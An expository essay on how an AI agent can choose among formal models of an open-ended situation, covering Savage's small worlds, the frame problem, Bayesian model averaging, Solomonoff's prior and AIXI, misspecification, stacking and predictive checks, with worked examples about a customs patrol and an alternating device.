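# How an AI agent should choose among formal models of an open-ended situation

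## Why choosing a model differs from reasoning inside one

An agent that reasons formally starts with a model of its situation, which specifies what can happen, what the agent can do, and how outcomes depend on its actions. It uses the model to update probabilities, derive consequences, and solve for a best plan. Mathematicians have a large and mature theory of these calculations, but much less theory of how an agent should arrive at a model in the first place. Outside a board game or a test suite, an AI agent has to arrive at one before it can calculate anything.

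Suppose an agent schedules a customs patrol that can watch one of two docks each night. Over the past ten nights, smugglers landed seven times at the north dock and three times at the south. In a statistical model, each night is an independent draw with a 0.7 chance of north, so the patrol should go north every night and can expect to catch seven landings in ten. In a game-theoretic model, the smugglers watch the patrol and pick their dock in response, so a patrol that always goes north catches nobody once they notice. If the two docks suit the smugglers equally well, the agent can guarantee catching at most half the landings on average, which it does by tossing a coin each evening to choose the dock.

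Both calculations are correct. If the smugglers follow a habit, deciding the patrol by coin toss catches two fewer landings in ten than the fixed patrol, but if they are watching, it catches five more. Rechecking the arithmetic will not help the agent decide which kind of smuggler it faces.

A *model* is a formal description of a situation that yields predictions, such as a probability distribution over what the agent will observe after each action. The *formalism* is the kind of mathematics a model uses, such as probability, logic, game theory or differential equations. The *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations that a model can refer to. For example, the ontology of the statistical patrol model includes nights and docks, and the game adds smugglers who have aims. A *frame* is a formalism together with an ontology, and the agent fixes it before reasoning inside it.

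Changing a model's ontology can reverse a decision even when the formalism stays the same. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, retells an example from the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. A pauper holds a lottery ticket that will bring him, with equal chances, nothing or 20,000 ducats. Someone offers him 9,000 for it. If the model includes only amounts of cash, the ticket is worth 10,000 and he should refuse. Suppose the model also includes what the cash is worth to him, and that this grows with the logarithm of his wealth. If he owns 100 ducats, the ticket is then worth about 1,300 to him, and he should sell. The same difference between models determines whether a merchant should insure his ship.

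An agent's *hypothesis class* is the set of models it can consider. Much of learning theory assumes *realizability*. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, define this as the assumption that the agent's prior, its probability distribution before seeing any data, gives at least some probability to the process generating the observations. Game theorists call the same property a grain of truth. If no model in the class is true, the agent faces *misspecification*. Demski and Garrabrant say that the agent's beliefs may then oscillate forever, events it rates at 70% may not happen 70% of the time, its estimate of something as simple as an average may be arbitrarily bad, and it may get causes wrong. They also give a reason to expect misspecification as the ordinary case: an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot hold an exact model of it.

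### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage's theory of choice, first published in 1954, is still the standard account of rational decision under uncertainty, and he openly acknowledged its limits. It requires a list of possible states of the world, a list of acts, and a consequence for each act in each state. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in the bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten.

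| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, that person behaves as though they had assigned a probability to each state and a value to each consequence, then chosen the act with the highest expected value. Most of the postulates require the preferences to be consistent.

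The table leaves out other things the cook might not know, such as whether one rotten egg spoils the whole bowl. Savage's remedy is to split the two states into four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. The same remedy can be applied to every further uncertainty, until a state is the entire history of the universe and an act is a plan for the rest of one's life. Savage called that project "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could come close to carrying it out, even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess.

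People therefore confine their attention to what Savage called small worlds, which ignore some distinctions between possible states. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 4,096 possible states, but a cook who cares only about the one brown egg among them needs just two, each covering 2,048 of the originals. Savage's son Sam Savage (2020), in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, explains the condition using the proverb about crossing bridges when you come to them. In a small world, unlike a large one, you can list all the bridges in advance, along with the chance of meeting each. *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) contrasts a manufacturer looking for the can that holds twelve ounces of soup with the least tin, which solid geometry can solve, with one designing a flight control system, who cannot list the operating conditions.

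Savage wrote, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds", and he suspected that the selection was a matter of judgement and experience for which no sharp general principles exist. He returned to the question later in the book with the example of Jones, who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible at the same price, and keeping his thousand dollars. The usual small-world analysis treats these as three certain consequences, but each is a gamble in the larger world. The convertible is fragile, and worth having only if Jones gets his long vacation somewhere warm. Illness in the family would make him wish for the cash, and inflation would make him glad to have either car.

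This can distort the probabilities an agent infers from choices. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer exactly as likely as a wet one, and a convertible is worth 3 to him in a sunny summer and 1 in a wet one, so 2 on average. He can choose between a ticket that delivers the convertible if the summer is sunny and a lottery ticket that delivers it with probability 0.7. The sun ticket is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the lottery ticket 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so he takes the sun ticket. In the small world, however, a convertible is one prize with one value, so his choice can only mean that he gives sunshine a probability above 0.7. Savage's formula for such cases gives 0.75. Jones's choices are consistent, but an agent that took 0.75 as a belief about the weather would pay 70 cents for a 50-cent bet, one that returns a dollar if the summer is sunny.

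Savage used the term "pseudo-microcosm" for a small world that satisfies every postulate but still yields the wrong probabilities. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by one, but he could find no usable test that did not refer back to the larger world, and he called this "ground for caution". An agent can therefore pass every check of internal consistency and still have picked a bad small world. Many economists have since applied the theory without restricting it to small worlds, and Binmore (2017) attacks this practice at length in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*.

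### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty in logic-based artificial intelligence in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules. After you paint an object a colour, it has that colour; after you move an object to a place, it is in that place. Suppose a red object is in the house, and an agent paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The agent can deduce from the rules that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

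An engineer could fix this by writing down what each action leaves unchanged, such as that moving an object preserves its colour and painting it preserves its position. Logicians call these additions frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, an engineer would need close to 100,000 of them. It would be far shorter to state a default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express that rule, because a default has to give way when an exception turns up (moving the object into a pot of paint, say), and in classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Logicians therefore built systems in which conclusions can be withdrawn. Odd cases caused trouble for some years, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow problem as "more-or-less solved".

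The wide problem is the one that bears on choosing a model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, imagined a robot whose spare battery sat on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulled the wagon out, but the bomb was on the wagon too. Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) summarises what happened to the robot's two successors: one was still working through everything that follows from moving a wagon when the bomb exploded, and the other, designed to ignore irrelevant implications, was still identifying them.

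Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must revise its belief about where the cup is, and also about where the spoon is if one was resting in the cup. It need not reconsider the room temperature. The robot has to work this out without examining every belief it holds, and which beliefs are relevant depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to register that the cup can now be filled, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to register that part of the shelf is now bare. One reply is that people also miss things, so an agent may stop early and accept some errors. Fodor answered that this does not settle when to stop.

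Fodor also had an argument about ontology. Suppose every particle counts as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching the refrigerator off then changes every particle in the universe, and it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. This property is contrived, but the assumption holds only relative to a sensible list of properties, and the logic doesn't supply one. According to Eric Lormand's *Frame Problem*, Drew McDermott and Hayes protested that such worries had no connection with the original problem. They were right about the logic. But the solved version of the problem starts from a given set of actions and properties, and an agent in an open-ended situation has to find that set first.

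Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, separate building a model from reasoning within it. Reasoning from everything one knows usually takes too much computation, so they propose that people build a model from a small, relevant part of their knowledge and reason only within that model. Reasoning within the model is probabilistic inference, which has known algorithms, whereas building it is a search among candidates for one that will be useful, and that search requires a definition of usefulness.

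### Parameters, models and the class

"Fitting a model" can refer to three different choices, and arguments about model choice often go wrong because they switch from one meaning to another. The patrol example illustrates all three.

The agent may be estimating a parameter, a number that a model leaves open, such as whether the chance of a north landing is 0.7 or 0.6. More nights of data will narrow the estimate.

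The agent may be choosing between models in the same class, such as one in which the chance is the same every night and one in which it rises at weekends. Data help with this choice too, along with some rule for how much to favour the simpler model.

Or the agent may be choosing the class of models. If every model it can consider treats the nights as unaffected by the patrol, it can estimate every parameter and rank the models perfectly without ever considering that the smugglers might react. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his examinations, he updates on the evidence exactly as Bayesian theory requires. Because he gave no probability to being less than brilliant, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to see his brilliance.

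An agent can always enlarge its class of models, for instance by adding models with reactive smugglers. This turns a question about the original class into a question about models within a larger one, which may be progress, but the larger class will also leave out some possibilities.

### Bayes' rule, the Bayes factor and KL divergence

Three pieces of arithmetic recur in every argument about this subject. *Bayes' rule* gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e*:

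P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

Suppose the patrol agent has two models. In the Habit model, each landing is at the north dock with probability 0.7, and in the Coin model, with probability 0.5. The agent initially gives each model probability 0.5. On the first night, the smugglers land north. The probability of a north landing, averaged over the models, was 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the probability of Habit rises to 0.35 / 0.6, or about 0.58.

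The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one model divided by its probability under the other. Each north landing contributes a factor of 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 in favour of Habit, and each south landing contributes 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which counts against it. The factors multiply, so seven norths and three souths give 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.28. From even odds, this raises the probability of Habit to roughly 0.69, so the ten nights are rather weak evidence.

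*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how fast such evidence builds up. It is the average log-probability a model loses by differing from the true distribution. If north landings really do occur independently with probability 0.7, the Coin model loses, per night,

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.082

Ten nights at that rate add up to 0.82, and *e* raised to the power 0.82 is about 2.28, which is the Bayes factor. The match is exact here because the record happens to contain exactly 70% norths. The agent should expect to wait about 56 nights to reach a Bayes factor of 100.

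Now suppose the ten landings were seven norths in a row followed by three souths. A human scheduler would suspect that the smugglers had noticed something. This order is evidence that both models may be wrong, but it doesn't change the Bayes factor, which still favors Habit over Coin by 2.28 because both models treat the nights as independent.

### The alternating device

In a simpler case, an agent watches a device whose readings always alternate (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on). The agent's hypothesis class contains two models, both of which treat the readings as independent. Model A assigns probability 0.4 to a 1 at every reading, and model B assigns it probability 0.7. Before each reading, the agent may bet on the result, winning 1 if right and losing 1.2 if wrong, or decline to bet. The agent therefore profits on average only if its bets are right more than about 54.5% of the time (1.2 / 2.2).

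Realizability fails here because neither model is true. The class leaves out the rule that each reading differs from the one before. Probability theory can easily express that rule, and an agent that had it would win every bet, so the failure comes from the class rather than the frame.

Theorists have given five main answers to what an agent in this position should do. It can widen the class to include every model a computer could run, and weigh them all under one prior. It can work with a single model for as long as the model passes tests against the data, and replace it when it fails. It can keep a set of models without assigning probabilities among them, and act only on what holds in all of them. It can treat the choice as a judgement about purpose, in the spirit of Shafer (1986). *Savage Revisited* describes an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game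 of chance, which may or may not be cogent. Finally, the agent can give the job to a learned system, such as the language model in Wong and colleagues' design, which writes a new model for each situation.

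## Weigh every model under one prior

An agent that cannot tell which model applies can give every model a weight, predict with the weighted average, and use Bayes' rule to update the weights as observations arrive. If its class includes every model that a computer could run, the agent never has to abandon a frame, because any frame it should move to already has some weight. For example, the class includes a program in which smugglers react to the patrol, and another in which each reading of the device differs from the one before.

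### Averaging and the penalty for complexity

Statisticians call this procedure Bayesian model averaging. A model's weight after the data is observed is its prior weight times its *marginal likelihood*, rescaled so that the weights add to one. The marginal likelihood is the probability the model gave to the data in advance, averaged over the values its parameters might take.

That average penalises needless complexity without a separate penalty term. In the patrol's ten nights, seven landings were north and three south. The Coin model can be compared with a Free model, in which the chance of a north landing could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The Free model includes 0.7, which fits the record better than Coin does, but its marginal likelihood also averages over values such as 0.1 and 0.95, which make the record far less probable. The result is 1/1,320,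 against 1/1,024 for Coin, so the record slightly favours Coin. With 70 norths in 100 nights, the record would favour Free by about 430 to 1.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, write the logarithm of the marginal likelihood as accuracy minus complexity. Complexity is the KL divergence between the posterior and prior distributions over the model's parameters. For a model with *d* free parameters, it is roughly (*d*/2) × ln *n* after *n* observations, which grows slowly enough that a useful parameter can improve accuracy by more than it adds to complexity.

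The penalty depends on details that a modeller may have chosen casually. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a parameter whose estimate will probably lie between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a spread of 10 to a spread of 100 hardly changes the estimate, but it divides the weight of the whole model by about ten. In one of the paper's simulations, the priors on the coefficients prevented averaging from settling on the true regression model, even though it was one of the fifteen candidates.

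### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one class of models and one prior for every prediction problem. Hutter defends both at length in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). The class contains every probability distribution that a program can compute, and some that a program can only approximate from below. A model's prior weight is 2^−*K*, where *K*, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A model that takes 20 more bits to specify than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight.

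Another construction gives the same predictive probabilities up to a constant factor. It runs a random program on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A coin toss sets each bit of the program, so a given ten-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries, and a given thirty-bit program about once in a billion. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the machine's output begins with it.

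Some of Hutter's arguments concern the choice of an ontology. Suppose an ornithologist records ravens as black or not black and treats every proportion as equally likely, so she gives the first raven probability 1/2 of being black. If she instead records them as black, white or coloured, again with all proportions equally likely, the probability falls to 1/3, though she has learned nothing about ravens. Solomonoff's prior changes by at most a constant factor when a short program can carry out the regrouping.

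The ornithologist's even-handed prior also makes general laws almost impossible to confirm. If she has seen *n* ravens from a population of *N*, and all were black, the probability that the rest are black too is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1). After a thousand black ravens from a population of a million, that probability is only 0.1%. Solomonoff's prior gives the law that all ravens are black positive weight from the start, because a short program can express it, and each black raven raises that weight.

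The universal class also avoids a problem with new theories. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it. An agent whose class lacked relativity would have to choose a prior probability for the theory once someone proposed it, after already seeing the evidence. In the universal class, relativity had a weight of 2^−*K* from the start. A theory built to fit the evidence gains no advantage, because its program has to contain the evidence, and the added length lowers its weight. Hutter concludes that, in theory at least, the agent never needs to update its class.

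### What a low prior costs

A very small prior weight does less damage than one might expect. Let μ be any model in the class, *w*(μ) its prior weight, and ξ the weighted average of all the models. The average is a sum of terms, none of them negative, so it is at least as large as μ's own term. For any data *x*,

ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*(μ) × μ(*x*)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln ξ(*x*) ≤ −ln μ(*x*) + ln(1 / *w*(μ))

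The left side is the average's total log loss, the standard score for probabilistic predictions. It exceeds μ's loss by at most ln(1 / *w*(μ)), no matter how much data there is. Under Solomonoff's prior, that bound is about 0.69 per bit of μ's description.

Suppose an agent adds a third model, C, to the two wrong models of the alternating device, A (probability 0.4 of a 1) and B (0.7). Under C, the first reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each later reading differs from the one before it with probability 0.9. A and B start with equal weight, and C starts with a millionth of A's. After the first pair of readings, each further pair, one 0 and one 1, has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under A and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under C, so it multiplies the odds of C against A by 3.375. C's weight exceeds A's after 24 readings.

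The bound gives nearly the same figure. C starts with one two-millionth of the total weight, which makes the allowance 14.5. A loses about 0.61 more than C at each reading, so it uses up the allowance in roughly 24 readings.

Without C, the agent grows more confident in A, which is wrong. A pair of readings has probability 0.24 under A and 0.21 under B, so after 100 readings the odds for A over B reach about 800 to 1. An agent that trusts A bets on 0 every time and expects to make 12 units. It actually loses 10, because it wins fifty bets at 1 unit and loses fifty at 1.2. An agent that starts with even weights on A and B, and bets whenever their average gives a bet positive expected value, does worse. It loses 14.8 units because at first it bets on 0 only right after seeing a 0. With C in the class, the same agent loses three bets in the first eighteen readings and wins every later one. It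 finishes about 75 units ahead, 90 better than without C, even though C started with a millionth of A's weight.

The bound limits the total loss but does not show when the losses will occur. In Hutter's example, a screen always shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound alone would allow about a million errors, but his sharper result shows that only a few errors occur after the first picture. The prior also has oddities. For example, after a long run of identical readings, it gives a break at reading 2²⁰ more probability than a break at a typical number of that size, because 2²⁰ is easier to specify.

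### From prediction to action

Hutter extended the theory to agents that act, and called the result AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI follows the policy π for which this sum is largest:

Σ *w*(ν) × *V*(π, ν)

The sum runs over all environments ν in the universal class, and *V*(π, ν) is the expected reward of π in ν, with later rewards counting for less. A policy covers every later step, so AIXI accounts for the future value of an experiment it runs now. Hutter calls the theory "parameterless" in the abstract of his original paper, which the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) include.

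No computer can run AIXI, because computing its weights would require solving the halting problem. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes AIXI as the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, and adds that versions restricted to a computable class of models remain impractical.

### When every model in the class is wrong

The derivation of the bound doesn't require μ to be true. Demski and Garrabrant compare the models to experts, and the agent ends up predicting almost as well as the best of them, even if none of them is right. Hutter proves that this holds for the universal class even if no program could compute the environment, since the universal average still does nearly as well as any computable predictor. Realizability therefore matters less for prediction than one might fear. But the best model in a small class may still predict poorly, and an agent may care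 about something other than log loss.

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when no model is true, the weights concentrate on whichever models are nearest to the true process in KL divergence as data accumulate. For the device, the nearest model is A, which is nearer than B by 0.067 per reading. If two models are equally near, the weights may never settle. Suppose an agent watches flips of a fair coin and considers only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 for heads. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds wander at random for as long as the agent watches, and the agent goes through long spells of near-certainty in each model.

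Bayesian inference does not always find the nearest model eventually, contrary to a folk belief that grew out of Berk's result. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give a simple counterexample in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They tossed a coin to generate each data point. On heads, they drew *x* at random between −1 and 1 and set *y* to zero plus noise. On tails, they put the point at exactly (0, 0). Their candidate models were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with the same amount of noise at every *x*. The best of these is the flat line *y* = 0, which had substantial prior weight. Yet as the data grew, the weight moved to polynomials of ever higher degree, and the predictions of *y* were bad.

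The points at (0, 0) cause the trouble, even though they lie exactly on the right line. The real noise is zero there and large elsewhere, which no single candidate can represent. A blend of wiggly curves can imitate it if they all pass close to (0, 0) and disagree everywhere else. The blend therefore achieves a better log loss than the flat line, as expected from the theory, but its curve is further from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayesian inference works for anyone who wants a low log loss. But here it failed to predict *y* with a small squared error, which is what most people want from a regression.

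Their remedy is to learn more slowly. Before applying Bayes' rule, the agent raises each model's probability for the data to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. A rate of 1 gives ordinary updating, and at 0 the agent never learns. In this example, their method for choosing the rate from the data gave about 0.4 and restored good predictions. When the model was correct, the method's predictions were hardly any worse than those of ordinary updating. They leave open how often real data behave this way.

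A lower rate would not solve the problem for the agent with the device. At a rate of 0.4, the odds for A over B after 100 readings would be about 14 to 1 instead of 800 to 1, and they would still be rising.

### Stacking

Bayesian averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, and with enough data it puts nearly all the weight on a single model. Yao and colleagues instead propose *stacking*, which chooses the weights so that the combined models predict best. The modeller leaves out each data point in turn, uses every model to predict it from the rest, and picks the weights that would have given the combined predictions the highest score on the omitted points.

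For the device, stacking gives A a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/3, because that blend gives a reading of 1 a probability of 0.5, which matches its frequency. At 0.5 no bet is worth taking, so the agent declines them all and breaks even, which is 10 units better than trusting A. It can't make a profit because no blend of A and B contains the rule that the readings alternate.

Yao and colleagues compared averaging and stacking on data from a bell curve centred on 3.4, using eight candidate curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Averaging ended up with the curve at 3, while stacking kept a blend and predicted better except in very small samples. When they added duplicates of the curve at 4, averaging shifted towards 4 because that model now had several shares of the prior, but stacking was unaffected. An agent that generates its own candidates will probably produce many near-copies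 of the same idea, which could skew averaging in the same way.

Stacking weights are unstable in small samples, and Yao and colleagues found that their approximation was poor with fewer than five data points per parameter. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats their warning that a weighted sum cannot reproduce data that arose from some other kind of combination. The bell curve at 3.4 is an example.

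A defender of the universal prior can correctly answer that the two-thirds blend of A and B is itself a computable model, so it already has a weight in Solomonoff's class, as C does. Stacking is therefore a remedy for agents with short lists of models.

### Priors that evidence cannot correct

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of a universal machine, which Hutter overlooks when he uses the word "parameterless". There are infinitely many such machines, and the length of a program depends on which one runs it. This does little harm to prediction, because switching machines changes every program length by at most a constant, and so the bound on errors also changes by a constant. Hutter admits that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary, but answers that an agent can first feed in all existing scientific knowledge, after which the choice among reasonable machines matters little.

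No such theorem can exist for action, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They start from any computable policy, however foolish, and imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They build a universal prior that strongly favours this environment. If the environment starts with 99% of the weight, its weight stays at 99% while the agent follows the policy, because the normal environment would produce identical observations. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than about 1% of the maximum reward.

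Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It gives every computable environment some weight, as a universal prior must, and the agent updates correctly throughout. But if the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the rest wrong, AIXI will follow it and do worse than an agent that guesses at random. Such priors are hard to rule out by requiring a natural machine, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one, and at the 1% setting a program for the ordinary machine needs only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

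Prediction and action differ because a predictor sees the next reading whatever it predicted, so every reading tests every model, while an acting agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, but it may never find out what it would have gained from another. Demski and Garrabrant accordingly note that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One result requires the environment to be a random draw from Solomonoff's prior, which nearly restates AIXI's definition.

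In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter proved a weaker guarantee, that no rival predictor does better than the universal average in one environment without doing worse in another. AIXI has the same property among policies, but Leike and Hutter also show that every other policy has it, because for any policy there is a computable environment that gives it more reward than its rivals.

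The usual reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed a variant of AIXI whose average performance approaches the best possible in any computable environment, whichever machine defines the prior. It does this by trying actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, since an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, so any action counts as the best available.

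Gilboa and colleagues object that an agent has nothing on which to base a single prior over every model. If each state describes everything relevant, then the states already include any information that might help to choose a prior, and the prior has to represent beliefs from before that information arrived. Solomonoff bases the prior on simplicity, but Leike and Hutter's results show that a lot can depend on which definition of simplicity the agent uses.

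### Agents that reason about each other

AIXI's model class contains only computable environments, but AIXI is not computable. An environment with a second AIXI in it is therefore outside the class, and each AIXI gives the true environment a weight of zero. Ordinary programs have a similar problem. If the patrol decides by simulating the smugglers, and the smugglers decide by simulating the patrol, neither simulation ever finishes.

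Game theorists know this as the *grain of truth problem*. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game come to play approximately an equilibrium if each gives some prior probability to what the others will actually do. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) The hard part is finding a class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. One small example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round and defect for good after any defection. A series of papers proved impossibility results for rich classes.

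A *reflective oracle*, introduced by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano in 2015, gets around these problems. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. One can ask a reflective oracle whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above, say, one half, even if that program consults the same oracle. A program could ask about itself and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. In such cases the oracle answers randomly. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

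Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied one. Their class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable prior over the class. They also consider players who do not know the rules of the game. These players use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one model at random according to the current weights and acting as if it were true. In any computable game, they come to play approximately best responses to one another. In the patrol's game, the patrol would come to play something close to the nightly coin toss without being told that it was playing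 a game.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the agent's models are whole universes that include the agent itself. It assigns a weight to each and predicts its own actions along with its observations. The class of models contains all computable universes and still satisfies the grain of truth condition. An agent that models itself this way can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Two identical copies can then both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where classical game theory requires both to defect.

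These results answer the objection that a universal agent cannot have a consistent model of a world containing other agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and colleagues also show that a program can approximate the strategies of agents that use the oracle ever more closely, though it can never determine how close its approximation is. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, agents built on reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

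### Agents with finite lists

Hutter answers the objection about computation by calling Solomonoff's theory a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate, and he lists data compressors among the successful approximations. Demski and Garrabrant agree that a theory can be worth having even if nobody could run it. But they doubt that this one idealises the right problem, since an agent smaller than its world has to do things that AIXI never has to do, such as think of a new hypothesis.

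Friston and colleagues' work shows how much the approach can do at a practical scale. Their simulated agent must discover the rule of a small puzzle involving three coloured balls. It computes which action would best separate the rules it is considering, takes that action, and discards the rules that fail. This partly answers the complaint about exploration, because the agent values information about which model is right. But the agent starts with a learned model of the puzzle and a set of possible rules. An agent like this facing the alternating device would quickly learn to prefer A to B, but it would have no way to come up with C.

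## Test a working model and replace it when it fails

Most scientists work with one model, look for signs that it is false, and rebuild it when they find some. They rarely weigh every theory that a computer could run. An agent that tests and rebuilds its model in this way doesn't have to list in advance everything that might be going on. It can also find out that all of its models are wrong, which an agent that only averages over a short list of models cannot do.

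### Updating inside the model, checking outside it

The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that scientists use different distributions to estimate a Bayesian model's parameters and to criticise the model. They estimate the parameters from the posterior distribution, which assumes the model is correct. They criticise the model by checking whether the actual data are unusually improbable under its predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities of possible data under the model.

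Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, develop this into a general account. They compare the scientist to an employer whose employee, a Bayesian reasoner, is certain that one of the possibilities on its list is the exact truth. The scientist knows this is wrong, because in social science, they say, every model in use is false and enough data would reject any of them. The scientist therefore has to supervise the employee by checking the model with some method other than Bayes' rule. A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this position falsificationist Bayesianism, after Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute its theories.

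Gelman's research on American voting followed this pattern. He and his colleagues began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others, but income affected votes equally in all of them. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that the effect of income was not equal, so they let it vary by state. With the new model, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they also wanted estimates for ethnic groups. The second model did not fit those data, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

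### A check on the alternating device

A *predictive check* compares the actual data with data the model would typically generate. The agent picks a feature of the data, simulates many data sets from the fitted model, and counts how often the feature is at least as extreme in the simulated data as in the actual data.

For the alternating device, a natural feature to check is the number of times the reading changes. Under model A, where each reading is independently 1 with probability 0.4, two neighbouring readings differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A run of 100 readings has 99 neighbouring pairs, so A predicts about 48 changes, with a standard deviation near 5. The device produces 99 changes, which is ten standard deviations too many and has a probability of about 2 in 10³¹ under A. Model B predicts about 42 changes, so it fails just as badly.

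The Bayes factor of about 800 in favour of A does not show this, because it compares A only with B. The predictive check does not require a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists around 1900 similarly knew from the orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and other anomalies that Newtonian physics could not stand as it was, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

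An agent can also check a model against the patrol's record of seven norths followed by three souths. These landings can be ordered in 120 ways, and any model that treats the nights as independent makes every order equally likely, whatever chance it gives to a north landing. Only two of the orders contain a single change of dock, so the probability of so few changes under such a model is 1 in 60. The order of the landings had no effect, however, on the Bayes factor between Habit and Coin.

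Whether a check exposes a model's error depends on the feature it measures. If the agent had counted 1s instead of changes, it would have found 50 where A predicts 40, give or take 5, and might have attributed the difference to chance. A model that gave 1s a probability of exactly 0.5 would have passed that check perfectly. Gelman and Shalizi take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo the idea of a *severe* test, one that would very probably have exposed the error if it were there. Passing a test means little if a false model would usually pass it too. An agent therefore has to decide which errors would spoil its decisions and design checks to find them, which requires some idea of how its model might be wrong. It also has to be careful with a feature it picked because the data looked odd, as anyone would with the patrol's record, and data from a few more nights would test the model more fairly.

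Gelman and Shalizi care more about how a model fails than whether it fails, because they built their models and already know they are false. Observing 99 changes when model A predicts 48 is a strong hint about what to build next, because the mismatch points directly to the assumption that readings are independent.

### Rules for giving up a model

An agent that checks its model must also decide how bad a failure has to be before it abandons the model. In 2012 the economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule for this, the hypothesis testing model. The agent follows Bayes' rule until it observes an event whose prior probability was below a fixed threshold. It then returns to a wider set of priors, which it had ranked by plausibility at the start, and switches to the one that is most probable given the evidence.

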